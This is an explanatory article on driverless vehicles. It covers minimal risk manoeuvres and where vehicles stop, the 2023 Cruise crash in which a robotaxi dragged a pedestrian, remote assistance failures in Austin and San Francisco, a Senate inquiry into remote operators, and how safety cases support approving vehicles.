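None of the main standards and regulations prescribes one of these places. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition in J3016 does not specify a location, and neither do the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance from 2026, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible outcomes include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The European Commission requires the "safest possible place", taking into account the traffic and the road, so the developer has to work out how safe each place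 is.

ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, not as quickly as possible, and accepts that the vehicle may break traffic rules to do so. The published part of the standard sets detailed requirements only for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, both of which it classes as traffic-lane stops. ISO is still revising its draft of the second part, on shoulder stops, so developers have a finished test procedure only for traffic-lane stops.

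The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once. Stanford CIS (2022), a law centre's commentary on J3016, describes an earlier proposal for a hierarchy of stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, also argue for hierarchies, because a vehicle can lose its abilities in many ways. With a hierarchy, the vehicle heads for the best place it can still reach, then switches to the next best if its condition gets worse.

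During the manoeuvre, the EU rules require the vehicle to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 108 km/h takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it would end up about 6 metres to the side of where the lane would have taken it, possibly in the next lane or off the road.

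The vehicle must also show passengers and other road users what it is about to do, for example with hazard lights. These help the driver behind react in time, but they are much less useful to an ambulance crew, who need to know whether the vehicle will move.

### Leaving the stop

Most of the rules don't cover what happens after the vehicle has stopped. The EU rules allow it to leave only when its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved. A car that restarted after only its own checks could therefore satisfy the EU rules but not the standard.

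If the cause of the stop remains, someone has to remove the vehicle from the road. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for this, or for partial faults such as losing one of two power supplies. The EU leaves instructions for taking over to the manufacturer's operating manual. In Germany, a remote supervisor checks the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes for returning to traffic. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the vehicle, only a driver at the scene may do so. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking also let a driver end the stop manually, which is less practical for an empty robotaxi on a motorway than for a car in a car park.

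If a part fails and a car stops in a motorway lane, a remote operator might try to move it slowly onto the shoulder. But the car could swerve into a faster lane, the radio link could drop halfway, and drivers who had taken the car for a stationary obstacle could be confused when it moved. At the EU's limit of 6 km/h for such a move, 300 metres would take three minutes. Leaving the car in the lane is also dangerous, so Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options.

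They reached this view by working through five of the 27 reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. This is enough to show that the rules have gaps, but not how often operators would face such a choice. In most of the cases they examined, the vehicle could start its manoeuvre and stop safely.

### Why "minimal risk" does not mean safe

In "minimal risk condition," "minimal" means the lowest risk among the stopping places available at that moment. If a car can stop only in a tunnel lane or on a blind bend, the less risky of the two is the minimal risk condition, even if it is a terrible place to stop.

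Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without reaching a safe state. Some of the same researchers earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that stopping this way could be considered unsafe.

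A car stopped in its lane may have performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, or a simpler vehicle function may have brought it to a halt after the automated driving system stopped working. J3016 and ISO 23793-1 use a separate term, failure mitigation, for this simpler function, but a driver approaching from behind has to avoid the stopped car in either case.

Regulators may not learn that a stop went badly. According to SAE's note on the draft UN rules, manufacturers need not report stops in unsafe places or conflicts that occur while the vehicle is stopping or stopped.

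### Stops that got in the way

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects cases in which stopping, or another failure to deal with people, caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Austin's worst case came in 2026, after a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. A robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi out of the way by hand.

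These cars could endanger people without hitting anything. San Francisco's transport agency has also reported robotaxis blocking fire stations, entering emergency scenes and requiring complicated steps before crews could take control of them. Learning how to move a robotaxi takes up time that crews need for treating patients.

The table in *When Stopping Fails* has 11 rows, drawn from news reports, a California hearing, the San Francisco agency and a court case. Tandon and colleagues chose publicly documented incidents to illustrate weaknesses in perception, planning and control. The table cannot show what share of stops go wrong, because a robotaxi that stopped without trouble in a side street would not have made the news. It also doesn't give the total number of stops or hours driven, so readers cannot use it to calculate a rate.

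The rows are not equivalent either. One concerns a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine, and another summarises repeated unplanned stops in a single entry. Some describe vehicles that kept moving when they should have stopped. Two rows may refer to the same traffic stop, since in one a robotaxi moved off after a San Francisco officer walked away from it, and in the other a robotaxi drove away from police. The table is good evidence that a stationary vehicle can do harm, which is enough to support Tandon and colleagues' argument that vehicles should be able to understand and respond to people in charge of a scene.

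### The Cruise crash

Another row of the table concerns a crash involving a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) owned, commissioned two reports on the crash, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. About two seconds later, a pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crossed in front of it.

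The pedestrian left the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, in full view of the robotaxi's camera, and the Nissan's driver later fled.

The impact threw her towards the robotaxi. She entered its lane about 21 feet ahead of it, and Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. But the software was no longer tracking her reliably as a pedestrian. It sent its first braking command half a second later, in response to an unidentified object in the lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

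The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. Most people expect a driver who has just hit someone to stay stopped, but the robotaxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car moved because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car's own body had hidden much of the impact area from its lidar. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's finding that this error led the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the lane beside the kerb, and a mapping error also contributed to its moving.

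The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never recognised that she was there. Her body resisted the car's movement, and a front wheel began to spin. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a tyre on her leg. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

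Remote staff connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already pulling over. A bystander alerted the emergency services, and the crews asked the staff not to move the car while they freed her.

Cruise said in a statement that California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that its car had dragged the woman it hit. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise had told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting her. The company recalled 950 vehicles in November.

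The timeline is fairly strong evidence because it includes many facts unfavourable to Cruise, but it still comes from the company's side. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. This affects the account of who knew what afterwards more than the second-by-second record. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted in places.

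### How a sensible rule did harm

Pulling over after a minor collision is a good general rule. Cruise also had reason to keep its cars out of the way, because people had complained for months about robotaxis blocking streets in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that these complaints could have influenced the design, though the reports do not establish this.

The rule works only if nobody is under the car, a condition few people would think to write down. A human driver takes this into account without being told. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

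The failure was partly in perception, since a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. Better impact sensors might have prevented the dragging, but every classifier makes mistakes, and a safety requirement can allow for them. Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. This rule would have kept the robotaxi in place despite the wrong classification, because the car had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away and then lost her. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiency.

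The European Commission's rule for crashes could lead to the same mistake. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The rule does not include a check for people under the vehicle between these steps. Other provisions, such as the requirement to give human life the highest priority, should rule out dragging someone, but a developer who programmed the crash rule literally could reproduce Cruise's sequence.

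### Calculating the risk of a stop

According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable by how often the vehicle stops, how risky its position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. Multiplying the three gives a simple measure:

crashes per driving hour = stops per hour × minutes stopped × chance of a crash per minute in that position

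Suppose a fleet drives a million hours and its cars make one such stop every 1,000 hours, or 1,000 stops in all. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Live lane | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes stopped each time | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of being hit, per minute | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected crashes in a million hours | 1 | 0.15 |

In the live lane, 1,000 stops of 10 minutes add up to 10,000 minutes, so a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 per minute gives one expected crash. The shoulder is 20 times safer per minute, but cars stay there three times as long because clearing them is less urgent, so the expected number of crashes falls by a factor of just under seven.

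A developer can also undo the benefit by making cars stop too readily. If the cars that use the shoulder stop ten times as often, the expected number of crashes is 1.5, which is more than for cars that rarely stop but do so in the lane.

The measure leaves out the risk of crashing on the way to the stopping place. A stop in the lane carries a total crash risk of 1 in 1,000, and a stop on the shoulder about 1 in 6,700. Moving to the shoulder is therefore safer if the extra manoeuvre causes a crash less than about once in 1,200 attempts. A car with one dirty camera could probably manage that, but one that has lost most of its sensing might not.

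### Adding the ambulance

Both figures cover only crashes involving the stopped car. To include delays to emergency crews, suppose a crew needs the blocked space once every 500 minutes when the car is in the live lane and once every 5,000 minutes when it is on the shoulder, and loses two minutes each time.

| | Live lane | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Crews blocked in a million hours | 20 | 6 |
| Total delay | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

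The shoulder figure is not zero, because emergency vehicles use the shoulder to get past traffic jams. ISO's definition of a road shoulder includes this purpose.

An average of forty minutes' delay in a million hours is misleading because it can make a serious delay seem negligible. The delay might not matter to most of the 20 crews, but one might be on its way to someone whose heart has stopped. Adding the delay to the crash risk would require deciding how many minutes of delay are as bad as a crash, and a vehicle's developer should not decide that without asking the crews.

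The calculation also assumes that stops and emergencies are unrelated, but they often have the same cause. Storms, power cuts and shootings can both stop robotaxis and bring out ambulances. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 stops in live lanes happen at an emergency scene, where a crew needs the lane once every ten minutes. Those stops would block 50 crews and the other 950 would block 19, for a total of 69 instead of 20.

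City streets are where developers are most likely to misjudge whether a car should stop in its lane. Traffic is slower there than on a motorway, so a stationary car is less likely to be in a serious crash, and a developer who considers only the risk to the car will favour stopping in the lane. But narrow streets also leave an ambulance the fewest ways around the stopped car.

### Stopping or driving on

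The case for stopping by default is that it requires little from a system already in trouble. A stopped car has no kinetic energy, and engineers can test a stop more easily than a drive to a distant exit. A vehicle that misjudges its own condition may do more damage the longer it keeps moving. Learned software may also keep driving for bad reasons, as the models in Gerstenecker and colleagues' simulator tests usually did when they were uncertain.

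There is also a good case for driving on cautiously. If an exit is two minutes away and stopping there carries almost no risk, then on the illustrative numbers, driving to it is safer than stopping in the live lane unless the car would crash more than once every 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of driving. That would be a very poor record even for a car with a damaged sensor. Driving to the exit also avoids delaying ambulances, which strengthens the case.

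The comparison works only if the developer knows roughly how impaired the car is. Engineers can test beforehand how a car performs when it reaches the edge of its domain in light rain or loses one of several cameras. In such cases, driving slowly to a better place should usually be the default. After the car collides with something it cannot identify, the developer has no estimate of how impaired it is, and moving even a metre could be the worst option.

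Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after a collision, despite public pressure to clear the road. Based on the numbers above, waiting a minute in a live lane adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit. If that crash would be as bad as dragging someone, moving at once is better only when fewer than 1 in 10,000 collisions trap a person. Nobody has published that proportion, but it seems very unlikely to be that low when the car has just lost track of a pedestrian.

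Some roads, such as a long bridge with no shoulder, have neither an acceptable place to stop nor a safe way to continue. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should not drive where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road well when everything works. A developer who followed this advice would have to check every stretch of a route for a stopping place the vehicle could reach, and might have to exclude the bridge and every trip that needs it.

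## Using remote staff when the vehicle is unsure

A driverless vehicle that cannot make sense of a scene can send a question to a person in an operations centre and continue its trip once it has an answer. Robotaxi companies depend on this more than most passengers realise. In the winter of 2025–26, a robotaxi in Austin acted on a wrong answer, and many robotaxis in San Francisco waited too long for answers.

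### Assistance, driving and monitoring

In remote assistance, a remote worker gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the worker does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. In remote monitoring, the worker watches one or more vehicles for signs of trouble without waiting for a request.

At most American companies, remote staff only assist the vehicle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US Senate that its staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla's staff may drive a car as a last resort. They can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they may not exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

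None of these arrangements replaces a backup driver. A person in the driver's seat can look in any direction, feel the car move and press a brake pedal, while a remote agent has only what the car's sensors send and often joins after the situation has developed. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres abroad. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 7.5 metres while an image travels abroad and a reply comes back. If the agent also needs three seconds to understand the image and respond, the car covers another 45 metres. The car has to avoid collisions by itself, and Waymo does not design its requests for remote help for that purpose.

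The agents are also shared among vehicles. Waymo said in its reply to the Senate that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

Remote assistance also depends on the vehicle detecting that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request it. Kröger and Brettin found cases in their scenario exercise where a faulty vehicle would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its design, and they ask whether someone should monitor vehicles continuously. But an agent watching 43 vehicles would probably miss a great deal, and an agent for each vehicle would cost about as much as a driver.

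### From a question to an answer

The details vary between companies, but a request usually goes like this:

1. The vehicle's software detects something ambiguous, and the vehicle slows down or stops if necessary.
2. It sends a request with sensor data and sometimes a proposed plan.
3. The company's software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must have a certificate for that type of request.
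4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests a different path.
5. The vehicle checks the advice against its current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. If advice does not solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

A Motional robotaxi might be blocked at a busy drop-off area. A remote agent could suggest two lane changes to get around the obstruction, and the car would make them only if its own sensors showed the lanes were clear. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

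A driverless car can check a remote agent's suggested path well, because it can look for obstacles along it, but it is much less able to check a fact the agent supplies. If the software requests help because it cannot tell whether a road is closed, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, which under Texas law require approaching drivers to stop.

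*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi drove past a school bus after consulting remote staff. The robotaxi was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the robotaxi's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

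The robotaxi behaved correctly until it received the answer. It would have complied with the law if it had stayed put until the bus stopped signaling.

If a car must stop for a school bus with active signals but cannot tell whether they are active, whoever answers that question decides whether the car stops. The remote agent therefore effectively made the decision, although its nominal role was only to supply a fact for the car to use. Checking for obstacles would have helped only if a child had already stepped into the lane.

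A specification needs to state how much doubt a remote agent's answer removes, because even an agent who is rarely wrong can leave a substantial risk when the car had good reason to stop. Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that signals requiring it to stop are active, and agents correctly answer whether they are active 99% of the time. In 1,000 encounters, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, or one in 12.

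A developer could require a second agent to confirm any answer that contradicts what the car's own software considers likely. If the two agents' errors were independent, the chance that the signals were active after two "No" answers would fall to about one in 1,100. But two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. Letting agents answer "I can't tell", and keeping the car stopped when they do, would also help. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly behind a bus with its signals off.

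Waymo treats its operating procedures as confidential, so outsiders do not know whether it had a requirement for handling doubtful or contradictory answers. Outsiders also cannot tell from the public account how sure the car was, what the agent could see, or whether the agent could answer anything other than yes or no. The NTSB is still investigating the incident and similar ones in the same school district.

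Senator Edward Markey, who led the Senate inquiry, has suggested that the agent may have lacked an American driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the signals were probably active for much longer than the fraction of a second an image takes to arrive. Markey also asked why the car followed the advice, which is harder to answer. Every company in the inquiry said its vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. This case clearly contradicts that, but a single case cannot show how often vehicles follow such advice.

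A human in the driver's seat might not have stopped either. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, presumably all with human drivers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

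According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and staff took longer to answer. Cars waited at intersections for responses, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

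The city's records show that the stops disrupted emergency services and public transport. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

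Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. At a city hearing summarised by the SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. So when remote assistance failed to keep a car from getting stuck, the hotline that crews used to get it moved failed too.

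### Did the requests cause the delay?

Waymo told a regulator that its cars stood at dark signals waiting for staff, and it had no obvious reason to invent this. Its admission is the best evidence that these waits at least partly caused the stoppages. The timing also fits, since the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, soon after the surge began.

Requests for confirmation were not the only cause of the delay. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic, more than two and a half hours before the surge. Waymo also attributes some of the 1,593 stops to congestion and to other drivers' erratic behaviour. It says cars waited for confirmation "in a subset of cases" but gives no number. The city cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, because its staff were keeping records to run emergency services,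 not to study robotaxis. They also think many incidents went unrecorded. Slow answers held up some cars and made the congestion worse, but nobody outside Waymo can say how much of the delay they caused.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair about the staffing and the late suspension. But the cars were also designed to wait until an agent dealt with their request, which is a matter for the specification. Waiting is a cautious choice for one car with a prompt agent, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block traffic across a city.

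A Level 4 vehicle has to handle the fallback by itself. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a car waiting for advice pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be the more appropriate label.

### How a queue grows

The arithmetic of a queue explains why a system that answers in seconds on an ordinary day can fail so badly. Suppose 1,000 vehicles ask for help at the same moment, 50 agents are on duty, and each request takes five minutes. The agents can deal with 50 vehicles at a time, so they need 20 rounds:

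1,000 / 50 × 5 minutes = 100 minutes

The average vehicle waits 47.5 minutes before an agent looks at its request. Doubling the staff would clear the queue in 50 minutes, which is still far too long to block an intersection. Cutting the time per request to 15 seconds would clear it in five minutes.

A queue can also build up without a sudden rush. Fifty agents who take five minutes per request can handle 600 an hour. If 700 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 100 an hour until requests slow down or more agents log in.

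The number of questions does not seem to have been the whole problem in San Francisco. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a ten-second answer, 70 agents could have provided them in about 17 minutes. This comparison is rough because the figure of 70 dates from February and those agents also serve other cities. Even so, it suggests that answers took much longer than usual, that cars sent repeated requests, or that few agents had the right certificate.

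The order in which remote staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculates that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests may be inadequate. If an agent answers the third car in a line first, that car still cannot move and may send another request, and the other cars wait longer for an answer.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars need to ask remote staff for help. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic signals, and an alert warns staff when such requests suddenly rise. When Zoox's remote staff are overloaded, the company brings in more people or takes cars out of service. These measures should help in the next power cut. In an earthquake, however, cars could send different kinds of requests and the radio link could fail too, so San Francisco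 wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies have tested with the city.

A more general remedy is to specify what the car does when remote staff don't answer. At an unlit traffic light, it might wait 20 seconds, then take its turn if it can see the intersection is clear, and otherwise pull over. If it goes ahead, it risks ignoring a police officer it has failed to detect, so the developer has to weigh that against the risk of blocking an ambulance.

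### What the Senate inquiry found

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. His office reported the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines these results with the companies' replies.

| Company | Where the staff work | Remote driving | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
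| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

These delays cover only transmission. Waymo says its average response, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds". That average doesn't rule out very long waits on a single bad evening.

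No company disclosed how often its vehicles request remote help. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The mix of problems has changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

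Markey's office argues that frequent requests for help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the company reported 400,000 paid trips a week at the time, so each trip could get less than two minutes of staff time on average, even if the agents were never idle. Waymo's cars do most of their own driving, but the Austin incident shows that a one-word answer can determine whether a trip is safe.

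The inquiry also criticised Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Agents need to know the rules where the car is driving to answer a question about a school bus, and Waymo says it trains them in those rules. The extra tenth of a second of delay matters much less when an answer takes seconds anyway. The replies do not include the most useful figure, which would be how often agents in each place answer each type of question wrongly.

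### The operator's job

According to Senator Markey's office, no federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate. California has training requirements for remote staff. EU rules require vehicles that rely on a remote operator to give the operator a view of the cabin and surroundings. In Germany, the operator must suggest another manoeuvre if a stationary vehicle requests one.

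Kröger and Brettin set out what an operator may have to do after a privately owned car has stopped:

- understand the task and the situation inside and outside the car, talking to the occupants if necessary;
- make sure that the cause of the stop is gone, or decide whether the car can continue briefly with a partial fault;
- plan the return to traffic, including another manoeuvre if the car's proposal is unsuitable;
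- switch off the automated system and take control, if necessary;
- monitor the car once it is moving, then hand control back.

Kröger and Brettin consider errors by remote operators likely. An operator may go from hours of monotony to sudden heavy demand, perhaps late in a shift, and may be slow to grasp what is happening. Several cars may need attention at once, in conditions the operator was not trained for. The data may also be incomplete, since most of it comes from the car's own sensors. If a damaged sensor caused the stop, the operator may be missing the same information as the car. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical to rely on people to compensate for a system designed to remove human error, though they expect operators to make fewer errors with experience.

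### Driving remotely only where the car can stop safely

Remote driving adds the danger that the connection will fail during use. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, an automated car reaches roadworks it was not designed to handle, and a remote operator takes over to drive it through before handing control back. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system is outside its operational design domain, so nobody can count on it to stop the car properly. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

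A better connection reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because the car's maker does not control the mobile phone masts or the number of people using them. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose limiting remote driving to places where the car can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. A separate on-board system would be used only for this manoeuvre. The safety argument would then rest on equipment that the maker can test, and the car would have a planned response to a lost connection.

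This differs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. It also goes further than Germany's new regulation on remote driving, which requires the manoeuvre but does not specify its design in detail. BSI Flex 1886, a British guideline, likewise requires the vehicle to have enough on-board automation to stop safely when the link fails.

The proposal could rule out many of the places where remote driving would be most useful. To stop safely among road workers, a car has to detect them and find a suitable space, and a car that can do this may need little help to drive through. The requirement is easier to meet at low speed. Suppose a car detects a lost connection after 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². From Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it stops within about 4 metres, a distance an operator could keep clear. From 50 km/h, it takes about 28 metres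 to stop, and somebody could walk into its path in that time.

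## Approving the vehicle and correcting it in service

No developer can prove that a driverless vehicle's specification is complete. Whoever approves the vehicle therefore has to judge how much harm the remaining omissions could do, and whether someone would notice and correct them in time.

### Conditions for deployment

Burton and McDermid want this decision to start with the difficulty of the task, which they call its systematic task complexity. It measures how hard it is to model everything that matters to a function and its surroundings. Recognising speed-limit signs is fairly simple by this measure, and recognising pedestrians in a city is not. A regulator would consider:

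- how confidently anyone can specify safe behaviour and a tolerable risk;
- how unpredictably the technology performs;
- whether engineers can understand what the system did, especially after an incident;
- whether suitable methods exist for testing it;
- whether the operator can monitor it on the road and detect a rising risk early.

Burton and McDermid expect the answers to be comparisons with familiar systems, since there is no agreed scale. A city robotaxi would do badly on the first point but could do well on the last, because the fleet's operator can record what its cars do. This is a good reason to make approval conditional on monitoring.

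A regulator can then restrict the vehicle until existing standards are enough to assess it, prohibit it, or let the manufacturer argue that other measures make it equally safe. Standards take years to write, and in 2023 Burton and McDermid still found too little guidance on matters such as reacting to emergency vehicles. A regulator that wants robotaxis in cities soon will therefore probably have to rely on the manufacturer's argument.

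With a numerical limit on risk, developers still have to argue that a vehicle is safe. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours. By the rule of three used earlier for test miles, a fleet would need to run 30 million hours without such an event to show that it meets this target, or 450 million miles at an average of 15 mph. Burton and McDermid therefore want developers to define further risk indicators before deployment, with a baseline from older systems, and to revise the targets as the fleet grows.

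### A safety case for school buses

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten requirements for the argument in a safety case. The researchers, who work at TU Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, took eight from earlier literature and added two from their own experience of writing and assessing such arguments. The table applies the resulting structure to a robotaxi that meets school buses.

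| Part of the argument | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The vehicle, its use and the terms | What counts as a stopped school bus in each state |
| Product | Features of the vehicle that reduce risk | The car stays put until the bus stops signalling |
| Process | How the company works, including its safety culture | Engineers test every software release on bus encounters |
| Compliance | Laws and regulations | State school bus law |
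| Conformance | Voluntary standards | A search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 |
| Soundness | Reasons to trust the argument itself | Outside reviewers try to refute it |

The main claim would be that the service poses no unreasonable risk to children getting on or off a bus. Suppose the fleet in one city meets 40,000 stopped school buses in a school year. The developer has recorded 60,000 realistic encounters without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most one in 20,000. At that rate, the cars would pass a bus illegally about twice a year. If one in 1,000 of those passes hit a child, a child would be hit once in 500 years.

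Someone still has to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable, and the answer may change as the service grows. In 50 cities of the same size, the cars would make 100 illegal passes a year and hit a child every ten years.

As with test miles, the recorded encounters have to resemble future ones, and the software must not have become worse since they were recorded. The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess. Reviewers can challenge each claim with a "defeater", which is a reason it might be false. One defeater here is that a change elsewhere in the software could make the car move off while the bus is still loading, and something very similar happened to Waymo in 2025.

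Loba and colleagues require the safety argument to cover every hazard the developer has identified, so it could look complete while omitting a hazard nobody thought of. Outsiders also rarely get to check the argument. The researchers complain that manufacturers' published safety reports often only imply a line of argument, and that Aurora published the structure of its argument without the evidence.

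A developer who writes the safety argument last may build it around whatever evidence is available. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, consider this habit widespread in the car industry and recommend starting the argument with the first design. At that stage, a developer who cannot say what would count as evidence of safety around school buses can still change the design. The developer then has to keep the argument up to date for as long as the vehicle is in service.

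### Two tests that can disagree

People judge a driverless vehicle partly by whether it injures fewer people than human drivers do and partly by whether it behaves acceptably, and a vehicle can meet either standard without meeting the other.

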